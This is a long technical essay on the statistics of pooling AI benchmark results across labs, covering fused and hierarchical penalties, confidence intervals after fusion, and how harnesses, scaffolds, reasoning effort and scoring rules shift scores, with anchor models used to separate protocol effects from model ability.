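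The term 1/(mn) is the squared error of merging when all labs agree. Disagreement adds δ² or 1/n, whichever is smaller, where 1/n is the squared error of estimating each lab separately. Outliers add ε/n, where ε is the fraction of labs that are outliers. A single outlier makes ε equal to 1/m, so it adds 1/(mn), about as much error as merging has when all labs agree.

Without outliers, the bound is roughly the squared error of merging or of separate estimation, whichever is smaller. The estimator achieves this without knowing δ. Duan and Wang also prove that, in general, no other method can improve on the bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

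This result is strong for a hundred datasets but weak for three. Even perfect merging of three equal test sets reduces the squared error only to a third, and the bound includes a constant that Duan and Wang leave unspecified. If that constant is more than three, the bound is no lower than the error of separate estimation. The bound therefore limits how much error pooling can add, but it doesn't show that three labs would gain anything. It also doesn't cover a bias that all the labs share, because δ leaves this out. With such a bias, pooling reduces the uncertainty around a wrong estimate, as *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (2026) proves for a simple average.

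### Hierarchical models and the squared penalty

A more familiar way to pool is a hierarchical (or random-effects) model, which Longjohn and colleagues applied to tasks. Applied to labs, it treats their true rates as draws from a common distribution, often normal on the log-odds scale. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses such models to decide when an evaluation has enough data. It reports that they give more stable estimates than either merging the data or estimating each rate separately, particularly when sample sizes are uneven.

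With a normal distribution, the model acts like a squared penalty. In the earlier two-lab example, the scores of 60% and 45% were 0.606 apart in log-odds, and their variances added up to 0.145. Replacing λ|a − b| with (λ/2)(a − b)² leaves a gap of

0.606 / (1 + 0.145λ)

At λ = 6.9 the gap is half its original size, and the estimates are 54.7% and 47.1%. At λ = 62 the gap is a tenth of its original size. No finite λ closes it, whereas the absolute penalty made the two estimates equal at λ = 4.2.

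The hierarchical model also relates λ to how much the labs' true log-odds vary. If their standard deviation is s, then λ is 1/(2s²) in this two-lab case. The λ that halves the gap corresponds to an s of 0.27, or about 7 percentage points near a 50% pass rate. An analyst who knows from other experiments how much differences in protocol usually change scores could use that to set the penalty.

Proportional shrinkage makes sense if every protocol differs at least slightly from the others, because exact equality would then never hold. It works less well with outliers. The next table repeats the three-lab example with a squared penalty that halves each lab's distance from the ordinary mean, and with the absolute penalty at λ = 10 points.

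| Observed scores | Merged | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 50%, 80% | 58.3% | 51.7%, 54.2%, 69.2% | 52.5%, 52.5%, 70% |
| 45%, 50%, 95% | 63.3% | 54.2%, 56.7%, 79.2% | 52.5%, 52.5%, 85% |

Under the squared penalty, the outlier's higher score raises the other two estimates by another 2.5 points. If a model estimates the strength of pooling from the data, one outlier also makes all the labs look dissimilar, which weakens pooling even among labs that agree.

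*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies proportional shrinkage to AI test results. It describes an entry in a competition to predict an AI system's outcomes on a benchmark from at most 31 observed outcomes. After s successes in n outcomes, the program predicts a success rate of (s + 2μ)/(n + 2), where μ is an average success rate from other evaluations. The borrowed average counts for as much as two observations. The program's squared prediction error, averaged over different amounts of data, was 24.6% lower than that of always predicting 50%.

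Little of this improvement came from borrowing. When Ergun and colleagues replayed the method on 79 public combinations of system and benchmark, the error was 0.2003 with the borrowed average and 0.1996 with a flat 50% in its place. Giving the borrowed average the weight of 32 observations raised the error to 0.2288. But this was a weak test of pooling across labs. For 46 of the 79 combinations, the program had too little history of the model and used a general average, which was close to 50%. The program also borrowed from other benchmarks, which are likely to differ more than two labs' runs of the same one, and it treated the same model under two harnesses as two different systems.

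Borrowing helped much more in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026), which pools tasks within a benchmark. The paper uses five attempts per task to estimate how often a model would succeed in all 60 attempts, and how its chance of at least one success grows over 60 attempts. On a large set of science questions, calculating these directly from each task's observed success rate gave an average error of 13.7 points, while fitting a shared distribution of success rates across tasks cut the error to 1.4 points. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the error fell by more than half. But when there were at least as many attempts as the measure needed, an unbiased estimate calculated from the counts was more accurate in every comparison. As in the break-even calculation, borrowing helps most when a dataset has little information of its own.

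### Choosing λ with three or four labs

Duan and Wang's theorem for means gives a formula for λ, in standard deviations of one outcome:

λ = 6√(2(log m + t)/n)

The guarantee requires t to be at least 2 and holds with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, which is 86% at t = 2. For three labs with 40 items each, λ is 2.36 standard deviations, or 118 percentage points. Two scores can't differ by more than 100 points, so this λ would merge the three labs whatever their results. With 500 items each, λ is 33 points, still far more than the 1.8 points that merging tolerates.

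The factor of 6 makes the proof work and isn't a practical recommendation. For the general version of their method, Duan and Wang suggest choosing the constant by cross-validation, which checks predictions on held-out data. Tang and Song did this with their household survey. A test set of 40 items is too small for this, because a five-point mistake in a pass rate barely changes the prediction error. Detecting that mistake at two standard errors would take about 1,600 held-out items.

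The error also depends on which held-out items are used to choose the penalty. In another simulation in the supplement, with six datasets, Li and colleagues used cross-validation to set a penalty that pulls merged coefficients toward zero. When the datasets differed most, checking predictions on the target data alone led to a stronger penalty and an error of 0.348, compared with 0.389 when predictions were checked on all the data. When the datasets were most alike, the errors were almost the same. A lab that wants to estimate its own pass rate should therefore tune on its own items, but it has too few of them.

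BIC needs no held-out data, but it merges labs too often because it penalizes the number of distinct values, which isn't the same as minimizing the error of each lab's estimate. For two labs with 40 items each, merging reduces error only if their true rates are less than 11.2 points apart, but BIC merges them whenever their observed scores are less than about 23 points apart. With 500 items each, the thresholds are 3.2 and 8.3 points.

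Estimating the strength of pooling from the spread of the scores doesn't work well either. The James-Stein estimator, a classic shrinkage method, multiplies each score's distance from the mean by

1 − (m − 3)/S

where S is the sum of the squared distances, measured in standard errors. With three labs m − 3 is zero, so the formula does no pooling at all. With four labs whose true rates are identical, it reduces the total squared error by a quarter, while merging would reduce it by three quarters. With ten such labs the James-Stein reduction is 70%.

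A Bayesian hierarchical model gives an answer even with three labs, but the answer depends heavily on the prior for how much labs differ. Suppose labs' true rates are normally distributed and an analyst knows three of them exactly. The 95% interval for the standard deviation among labs in general would still run from about half the observed value to more than six times it. With four labs, the upper end would be 3.7 times the observed value. Three or four labs' scores are therefore too few to determine how strongly to pool them, and most of that information has to come from elsewhere.

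### Confidence intervals after fusion

If a method fuses two labs and the analyst then calculates a confidence interval as if they had been known all along to be equal, the interval does not account for the chance that the method fused them wrongly.

Suppose two labs with 40 items each have true rates of 40% and 60%. BIC merges them in roughly 60% of repetitions, because random error often leaves their observed scores less than 23 points apart. When it does, the usual 95% interval around the merged rate contains a given lab's true rate only a little more than half the time.

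A method can adapt well to the unknown differences between labs without its users being able to tell how well it did. Duan and Wang explain why their error bound can't be calculated from the data. The bound depends on δ, which measures how much the labs differ, and any estimate of δ has an error of about 1/√n. The square of that error is 1/n, which is as large as the bound ever gets. For two labs with 40 items each, the observed gap has a standard error of 11.2 points, as large as the gap at which merging their data stops reducing error.

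A lab can keep at least 95% coverage by centring its separate interval on the pooled estimate and widening it by λ on each side, because no estimate moves more than λ from its own dataset's mean. The resulting interval is wider than the separate one, so pooling can improve the estimate without giving the lab any grounds to report less uncertainty.

A lab can justify a shorter interval than its own data gives only if outside evidence limits how much the labs differ. If earlier experiments showed that each of three labs' true rates was within 3 points of their average, each lab could take the merged interval of plus or minus 8.9 points and add 3 points to each side. The resulting margin of 11.9 points is smaller than the 15.5-point margin for a separate 40-item score. The advantage disappears once the limit reaches 6.5 points, which is also where merging stops reducing the error.

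Tironi and colleagues use BIC to choose how many components the shared distribution has, then calculate intervals as if that number had been fixed beforehand, which raises a similar issue. In a test on 30 competition problems, the intervals still contained the reference value for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide, which made this more likely.

### When labs test different mixes of settings

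So far, each lab has had a single pass rate. With covariates, merging can also go wrong by producing an effect unlike that in any of the labs.

Suppose labs A and B each do 100 runs to measure the effect of a larger token budget. Lab A scores leniently and uses the large budget in most of its runs. Lab B scores strictly and uses the small budget in most of its runs.

| | Small budget | Large budget | Effect |
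|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 60% of 10 runs | 70% of 90 runs | 10 points |
| Lab B | 30% of 90 runs | 40% of 10 runs | 10 points |
| Merged | 33% of 100 runs | 67% of 100 runs | 34 points |

The larger budget adds 10 points in each lab, yet the merged data show a gain of 34. Most of the large-budget runs come from the lenient lab, so the merged gain includes the difference in leniency between the labs as well as the effect of the budget. More runs in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias. Giving each lab its own intercept, as Wang, Wang and Song did for their regions, yields the correct estimate of 10 points here.

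He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *TransFusion*, give the general formula for linear regression. Let Δₖ be the difference between dataset k's true coefficients and those of the target dataset. The matrix Σₖ describes how much the covariates vary in dataset k and how they vary together. With K other datasets, the bias of merging is

(Σ₁ + … + Σ_K)⁻¹ (Σ₁Δ₁ + … + Σ_KΔ_K)

For their own method, which uses a fused penalty to pull each dataset's coefficients toward the target's and then averages the results, the bias is only

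(Δ₁ + … + Δ_K)/K

The matrices in the merged version let a difference between labs in one coefficient, such as the intercept, change the estimate of another, such as the budget effect. The plain average treats each coefficient separately. For example, averaging labs A and B's own budget effects gives 10 points, whatever their intercepts are.

Li and colleagues show in the supplement that merging can fail even when every dataset's coefficients are close to the target's. In their example, two datasets differ from the target in a single coefficient, by the same amount in opposite directions. These differences would cancel if the covariates had the same correlations in every dataset. When the correlations differ slightly, some error remains and spreads over all the coefficients. The total error grows with the square root of the number of coefficients, so it can become arbitrarily large. This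 problem matters in studies with thousands of genes but much less in AI tests with three or four covariates, where an unbalanced mix of settings like the one in the table is a more serious danger.

He and colleagues tested their fused method in simulations with 500 covariates, 150 target observations and up to nine other datasets of 200 observations each. When the covariates had the same distribution in every dataset, its error was similar to that of Trans-Lasso, which starts by merging the datasets. When the distributions differed, the fused method's error stayed about the same, but Trans-Lasso's rose considerably. With only a few other datasets, Trans-Lasso then had a larger error than using the target data alone.

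Like a plain average, the fused method is biased when the other datasets all differ from the target in the same direction, because their differences don't cancel. He et al. add an optional step that uses only the target data to estimate the remaining difference and correct for it. This helps if the target dataset is large enough, but if it is too small, the noise in the correction can outweigh the bias it removes. In that case, according to their theory, it is better to leave the step out.

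## How far do protocol differences between testers move scores?

With 40 items per lab, merging two labs' scores reduces error only if their true pass rates are within 11.2 percentage points of each other. That limit falls to 5 points with 200 items per lab and 3.2 points with 500. Some protocol changes move a model's score by a few points, and others by 30 or more.

### Which items the tester ran

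In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present a common file format and a public database for evaluation results, which they use to compare runs item by item. They reran three older open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a harness whose developers at Stanford University publish their raw results. They compared each official run with a local one that followed the same recipe, and the items matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three were all on Entity-Matching, where the model judges whether two product listings describe the same product.

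Batzner and colleagues compared the text of the items in two runs of Entity-Matching and found no matches, although both runs had 1,000 examples with the same ID numbers. An analyst who joined the runs by ID number would have found 1,000 false matches. HELM samples rows from a table with a fixed random seed, and a newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different products.

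Drawing two random sets of items from the same table adds sampling error to a comparison but doesn't bias it. With 1,000 items in each set and a 50% pass rate, the standard error of the difference in scores is 2.2 points. An analyst who trusts the ID numbers may treat the runs as two tries at the same items and report too small an error.

Bias arises when testers choose which items to leave out. Suppose a developer drops 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks because they won't run on its machines, and its model passes 60% of the rest. The model's score on the full set would be between 57% (if it failed all 25) and 62% (if it passed them all). With test sets this large, a shift of three points is close to the limit for pooling.

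Testers can also use different parts of one benchmark. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score runs from 0 to 100%, like a pass rate, but compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official setup. It scored 7.8% on the leaderboard, which uses a separate, unpublished set of games. This difference doesn't show that the public games are easier, because there are only 25 of them and the standard error of a 13.3% score on 25 games could be nearly 7 points.

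### The prompt and the harness

In the best-known example, from 2023, Meta's open model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, under the HELM harness and 48.8% under the LM Evaluation Harness. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain the 14.9-point gap.

Harnesses can mark a multiple-choice question in different ways. One method is to have the model write an answer and search it for the right letter. Another is to check which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability, without having it write anything. The harness usually also supplies the prompt, including the instructions, the layout of the options and any worked examples. A model may be able to answer correctly, but not in the form that one harness requires. The MMLU figures don't separate the effects of the prompt and the marking, so the 14.9 points include both. Batzner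 and colleagues keep both scores in their database as valid records, without judging which is correct.

Newer models still show gaps of this size. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected published scores from many sources and found that three organisations had reported accuracies for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. That gap is more than eight standard errors wide. They think the setups probably differed, but they can't say how because few published results include the settings.

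### The scaffold

Scaffolds differ in the tools they offer, what they show the model after each step and when they stop it. Batzner and colleagues' database includes results from CocoaBench, a test of digital agents. GPT-5.4 solved 45.1% of the tasks with each of two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, but 36.6% with a third, Cocoa Agent. Cocoa Agent also cost the most, at $2.30 per task compared with $0.70 for Codex, so lower spending does not explain its lower score.

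The gap was much larger on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% (35 of 45 tasks) with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% (19 of 45) with CORE-Agent. This 35.6-point gap is far larger than chance would explain, since its standard error would be under 10 points even if the two runs had used different tasks. Which scaffold scores higher also depends on the model, as the older Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent.

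### ARC-AGI-3 under two setups

A game in ARC-AGI-3 can take many actions, so the score depends on how much of the earlier ones remains in the model's context. OpenAI found that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

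ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, now reports results from two setups. It calls both harnesses, although they also do part of a scaffold's job. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for the model of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

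GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100% on the setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap between the setups narrowed from 37 points for the earlier model to 30 for this one, but only because the standard score rose while the adapted score was already close to 100%.

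Mixing the two setups can badly distort a comparison between models. The results table's single ARC-AGI-3 column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, an apparent gain of 92 points. GPT-5.6's score came from the standard setup and GPT-6's from the adapter. With the standard setup for both models, the gain was 55 points, so the change of setup accounts for the other 37. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result may come from either setup, but the results table doesn't mark which one each score used.

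OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings it uses in its own products, since those best match real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different quantities. Someone deciding whether to use GPT-6.2 Astra wants to know how it performs with the features its developer built for it, while someone comparing models under the same minimal conditions wants the standard score. The average of the two scores, 85% for Astra, is of no use to either person.

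### Token and time budgets

A larger budget lets a model reason longer, check its work or try another approach. Developers often let users control this through a reasoning-effort setting. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort under both harnesses:

| Effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
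| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the adapter. A single effect of effort estimated from both would be wrong for each.

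The table also shows that "budget" can mean several things. From medium effort upwards, the standard runs scored higher and cost less as effort increased. If one lab recorded effort and another recorded dollars, an analyst could conclude from the first lab's data that a larger budget helps and from the second lab's data that it hurts. Even the effort setting doesn't track scores consistently, since the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

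The effect of a time limit also depends on the rest of the protocol. ARC Prize found that runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times faster overall, so a tester who stopped every run after an hour would cut off many more of the standard runs and would measure speed as well as ability.

### Attempts and scoring rules

Some testers report the average over several attempts at each item, and others count an item as passed if any attempt succeeds. The second rule always gives a score at least as high. Suppose a model passes 50% of single attempts. If every item were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on 97% of items. In practice some items are much harder than others. If the correlation between attempts were 0.48, as in the ClawsBench pilot, and pass rates followed a beta distribution across items, the figure would be about 76%, which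 is still 26 points higher than the average over attempts.

Batzner and colleagues found an accidental protocol difference in their rerun. WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, requires five completions per item. The local run stored all five, but the official HELM files contain only one. For each of the three models, the local and official scores agreed on about 92% of the item-and-metric pairs. The average scores can therefore differ by at most about 8 points, and by less if some disagreements were in opposite directions.

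Part of that disagreement is plain randomness, because WikiFact runs at a temperature of 1. If an item has probability p of a pass, two independent runs agree on it with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Two runs under identical protocols would agree on 92% of items if every item had a 4% chance of a pass, and on only half if that chance were 50%. Item-level agreement below 100% therefore doesn't prove a protocol effect, and an analyst has to check whether one run passes more of the items on which the two differ.

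Scoring rules can also produce different numbers from the same output. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, with lower values being better. The analyst adds up the model's loss L over the whole text, divides it by a count N and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(L/N)

To calculate perplexity, a script released with GPTQ, a method for compressing models, divides the total loss by the number of tokens, while the LM Evaluation Harness divides it by the number of words. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, with the same total loss, Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. For OPT-6.7B, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29.

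An analyst who knows both counts can convert one measure into the other exactly. Giving each lab its own intercept would not be enough, because the shift depends on the model. On a log scale, the shift is 0.48 for Llama-2-7B and 0.12 for OPT-6.7B, because the two models split words into tokens differently.

How testers count refusals also affects scores on pass/fail tests. Suppose a model answers 30 of 60 biology questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and refuses six. Its score is 60% if the tester counts refusals as successes, as in OpenAI's upper estimates, and 56% if the tester leaves them out, as SecureBio did.

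### The computing environment

The same model can give different answers on different machines, even when the test settings allow no deliberate randomness. In the HELM rerun, the largest discrepancy on matching items was for Pythia-6.9B on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a reasoning test. The official run scored zero, while the local run scored low but above zero. The settings fix the temperature at 0 and end an answer at the first line break. Every answer in the official run began with a line break, so HELM cut them all to nothing and marked them wrong.

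The two runs used different software to serve the model. HELM sent the official requests to a hosting company, Together.ai, while Batzner and colleagues ran the model locally with a Hugging Face library. They had to work out this difference from old files and source code because the published settings didn't include it. A few smaller disagreements remained on other tests, mostly for Pythia. In these cases the answers themselves differed, and Batzner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was numerical precision, the tokenizer, the exact copy of the model or something else.

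### How often testers disagree

Reuel and colleagues also counted disagreements across their whole collection, which contains 101,955 results from 30 organisations. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark combinations, leaving about 900 with scores from several parties. In 7.2% of these, the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range (5 percentage points for a pass rate). Yet among what Reuel and colleagues call multi-organisation metric groups, 94 of 181, or 52%, exceeded the same threshold.

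The two percentages have different denominators. A metric group contains several organisations' scores for one model on one benchmark by one metric. The 181 groups can come from at most 181 of the 900 combinations, so more than 700 combinations have no such group, presumably because the organisations reported different metrics or different parts of the benchmark. These combinations can't show a disagreement, but they still count towards the 900. About 65 combinations did show a disagreement, which is at least 36% of those that could have. For an analyst with two comparable scores, 52% is the more relevant figure.

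That figure doesn't measure protocol effects alone, because the threshold takes no account of sampling error. Suppose two testers used identical protocols on different items and the true pass rate was 50%. Luck alone would often put their scores more than 5 points apart:

| Items per tester | Chance of a gap above 5 points |
|---|---|
| 40 | 58% |
| 100 | 44% |
| 200 | 29% |
| 500 | 11% |

If all 181 groups came from tests with fewer than 100 items, luck could explain nearly all the disagreement. But many public benchmarks are much larger, and testers who run the same items share much of the luck, so luck probably explains a minority of the 94 cases. Reuel and colleagues' threshold also misses some gaps that are large enough to make merging scores unhelpful, such as a true difference of 4 points between two labs with 500 items each.

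Some flagged gaps may be between different models. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the example doesn't give the size. A 41-point gap between a small model and a large one would not be surprising.

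### Comparing the gaps with the break-even limit

For two labs with n items each, merging reduces the error if the gap g between their true rates, written as a fraction, satisfies

n < 1/(2g²)

The last column of the table applies this to the measured gaps, treating them as the true gaps and using the outcome variance at a 50% pass rate. The limits would be lower at other pass rates.

| What differed | Model and benchmark | Scores | Gap (points) | Largest test set per lab |
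|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | GPT-5.4, CocoaBench | 36.6%, 45.1% | 8.5 | 69 items |
| Prompt and harness | LLaMA 65B, MMLU | 48.8%, 63.7% | 14.9 | 22 items |
| Memory between actions | GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3%, 100% | 29.7 | 5 items |
| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | 42.2%, 77.8% | 35.6 | 3 items |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 (Standard) | 17.5%, 62.7% | 45.2 | 2 items |

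Two labs with 40 items each could merge their results despite the CocoaBench gap. With the gap between harnesses on MMLU, only the smallest test sets in use could be merged, such as OpenAI's hacking tests with 20 and 22 items. With the other three gaps, merging without adjustment would make the estimates worse for any test set a lab is likely to run.

These cases are atypical, because people tend to investigate and publish gaps that surprise them. Testers who use the same harness and recipe can get much closer scores, as in most of the HELM comparisons. Of the 166 models with MMLU-Pro scores from more than one organisation, Reuel and colleagues flagged only six for disagreement, although some of the others may have had no comparable metric. Agentic tests leave more of the protocol to the tester, and all the largest gaps in the table come from them.

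### What a covariate can adjust for

An analyst can adjust for a setting if the labs recorded it on a common scale, if it varies in the pooled data, and if its effect is similar across labs. Token limits, time limits, temperature and reasoning effort can meet these conditions, but the effort table shows that they don't always. If some labs used the Standard harness and others the Provider Adapter, the analyst would have to estimate a separate effect of effort for each harness. Six levels of effort and two harnesses give 12 expected scores, which is too many to estimate well from a few labs with 40 items each.

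Analysts don't need a covariate for differences in the number of attempts or scoring rules if the labs release item-level data. With five recorded attempts per item, an analyst can calculate either the average success rate or the share of items with at least one success, and can choose how to count refusals. Analysts usually can't do this with a published summary score, because many different averages are compatible with the same any-of-five score.

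Some protocol differences change what the test measures. A model run in a scaffold with different tools is a different system, and a test with safeguards off measures what the model can do rather than what its users can get from it. A selected subset of items can measure a narrower or easier skill than the full benchmark. An analyst could still use a covariate to estimate the size of such a difference. For ARC-AGI-3, this might recover the 30-point gap between two setups, but the analyst would have to decide beforehand which setup the pooled estimate should describe.

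Faults such as Pythia's empty answers call for a new run, because an adjustment would only estimate how much the fault distorted scores on average. It also can't recover answers that the harness discarded before scoring.

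## Can pooled data separate a protocol difference from a real one?

To adjust for a protocol difference, an analyst first has to estimate how far it moved the scores, and pooled data don't always allow that. Suppose the outcome of each attempt follows this formula:

log-odds of a pass = θₘ + γₜ − bᵢ

Here θₘ is the ability of model m, bᵢ is the difficulty of item i, and γₜ is the protocol effect of tester t, which is positive if the tester's protocol makes items easier to pass. A score depends on ability and protocol effect only through their sum, so an analyst who wants to compare models has to separate the two.

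### When each lab tests only its own model

Suppose two labs run the same items, all equally hard. Lab A's model passes 60% of them and lab B's passes 40%. In log-odds, the scores are 0.405 and −0.405, a gap of 0.81. Many combinations of ability and protocol would produce this gap:

| Explanation | Ability gap | Protocol gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A has a better model | 0.81 | 0 |
| Lab A has an easier protocol | 0 | 0.81 |
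| Some of each | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Lab A has a worse model and a much easier protocol | −0.50 | 1.31 |

All four rows predict exactly the same scores, so the scores can't be used to choose between them. Statisticians say that the split is not identified. Running more items doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the total gap more precise. The standard error of the 0.81 gap falls from 0.46 with 40 items per lab to 0.05 with 4,000. Using the same items at both labs rules out a difference in item difficulty, but it doesn't separate ability from protocol.

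Adding a penalty produces a split, but the split comes from the penalty. Suppose the analyst includes both ability and protocol effects and penalises only the difference in ability. Even a tiny λ then makes the abilities exactly equal, because the fit can move the whole gap into the protocol effects at no cost. Penalising only the protocol difference has the opposite result, a better model at lab A and identical protocols. With a squared penalty on both, as in a hierarchical model, and enough items to make random error negligible, the estimated ability gap is

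0.81 × s² / (s² + r²)

where s is the standard deviation the analyst assumes for abilities and r is the one for protocol effects. If the two are equal, the ability gap is 0.41. If abilities vary twice as much as protocol effects, it is 0.65.

Many analyses have no protocol term. A strong penalty then gives both models a pass rate of 50%. BIC would also choose this result with 40 items per lab, because the scores are less than 23 points apart. With 500 items per lab, it would keep the labs separate. Any equality the penalty produces is an assumption, and neither result is evidence about the models alone, because a protocol difference could have created the gap or hidden a larger one.

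### What an anchor model adds

Now suppose both labs also test one shared model, the anchor. It passes 55% of the items at lab A and 45% at lab B. Its ability is the same at both labs, so apart from random error, the difference between its scores must come from the protocols.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab's own model | 60% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Anchor model | 55% | 45% | 0.40 |
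| Left for the models | | | 0.41 |

About half of the original gap was due to the protocols. Under lab B's protocol, lab A's model would pass about 50% of the items, compared with 40% for lab B's own model.

This correction removes a bias but adds random error, because it uses four scores instead of two. With 40 separate items behind each score, the remaining gap of 0.41 has a standard error of 0.64, so the true gap could easily be zero. For a gap of 0.41 to exceed 1.96 standard errors, each score would need about 380 items. Each lab can reduce the error by giving the anchor the same items as its own model. If the two scores at each lab were correlated at 0.5, the standard error with 40 items would fall to 0.45.

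A fused penalty can still undo the correction. To find out which labs are comparable, an analyst might penalise only the difference between the labs' protocol effects and leave the abilities unpenalised. With 40 items, the anchor's gap of 0.40 is less than one standard error, so selection by BIC would set it to zero and attribute the whole 0.81 to the models. It would keep the protocol effects separate only with about 370 items per score. With fewer items, the analyst is better off keeping the imprecise correction and reporting its error.

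An analyst can use an anchor to measure a protocol effect without knowing its cause. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects AI benchmarks, scored the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, while Anthropic had reported 65%. The difference was hard to explain because information about the settings was missing, but an analyst could still use its size, 0.42 in log-odds, to compare other models that the two organisations tested in the same ways.

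However, the anchor must be the same model at every lab. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that testers had used two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April 2026. If one lab had tested the early version and another the later one, the analyst would have mistaken the model's improvement for a protocol effect. An anchor should also pass a moderate share of the items. At a pass rate of 95% on 40 items, the variance of the log-odds is about five times as large as at 55%.

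Not every lab has to share the same anchor. If labs A and B share one model and labs B and C share another, the analyst can compare A with C through B, but the errors of both links add up. Results on CocoaBench, a test of digital agents in Batzner and colleagues' database, form such a chain, with scaffolds in place of labs. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.5% with Claude Code, Anthropic's, a gap of 0.88 in log-odds. Both models also ran in a third scaffold, OpenClaw, where they scored 45.1% and 34.0%, a gap of 0.47. If each scaffold helps or hurts every model equally, the remaining 0.41 comes from the difference between Codex and Claude Code.

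These results can't test that condition. The CocoaBench table has six scores from three models and four scaffolds. With one scaffold as the zero point, the formula has six unknowns, so it would fit any six scores perfectly.

### Does a protocol shift every model alike?

The anchor correction subtracts one model's protocol shift from another model's score, so it is correct only if the two models' shifts are equal in log-odds. CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce research results, provides a check because two models ran in the same two scaffolds.

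| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +1.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −0.36 |

An analyst would conclude that Claude Code makes the tasks much easier if the anchor were Opus 4.5, but slightly harder if it were Opus 4.1.

Chance can explain the fall for Opus 4.1, which is only four of 45 tasks. Its shift has a standard error of 0.42 if we treat the two runs as using separate tasks. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two models' shifts, which is 1.92 with a standard error of 0.63. The scaffold almost certainly helped Opus 4.5 more than Opus 4.1, whether or not it harmed Opus 4.1.

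The choice of anchor can reverse a comparison. Batzner and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.2% with Claude Code and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 35.6% with CORE-Agent. To compare them, an analyst could predict how Sonnet 4.5 would have done with CORE-Agent. With Opus 4.5 as the anchor, the prediction is 26%, which would make Sonnet 4.5 worse than Sonnet 3.7. With Opus 4.1, it is 70%, almost double Sonnet 3.7's score.

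Averaging over many anchors would better estimate the typical shift, but Sonnet 4.5's own shift could still be far from typical. More items wouldn't solve this either. The only direct way to learn how a protocol affects a particular model is to run that model under both protocols. Otherwise, the analyst needs at least two anchors, preferably similar to the models of interest, to see whether their shifts agree.

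### Linking tests through shared items

Researchers in educational testing have long compared people who took different exams. Without the protocol term, the formula above is the Rasch model of 1960, the simplest model in item response theory, which explains each answer by the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies it to language models. An initial calibration estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers, and later tests can use items suited to each language model.

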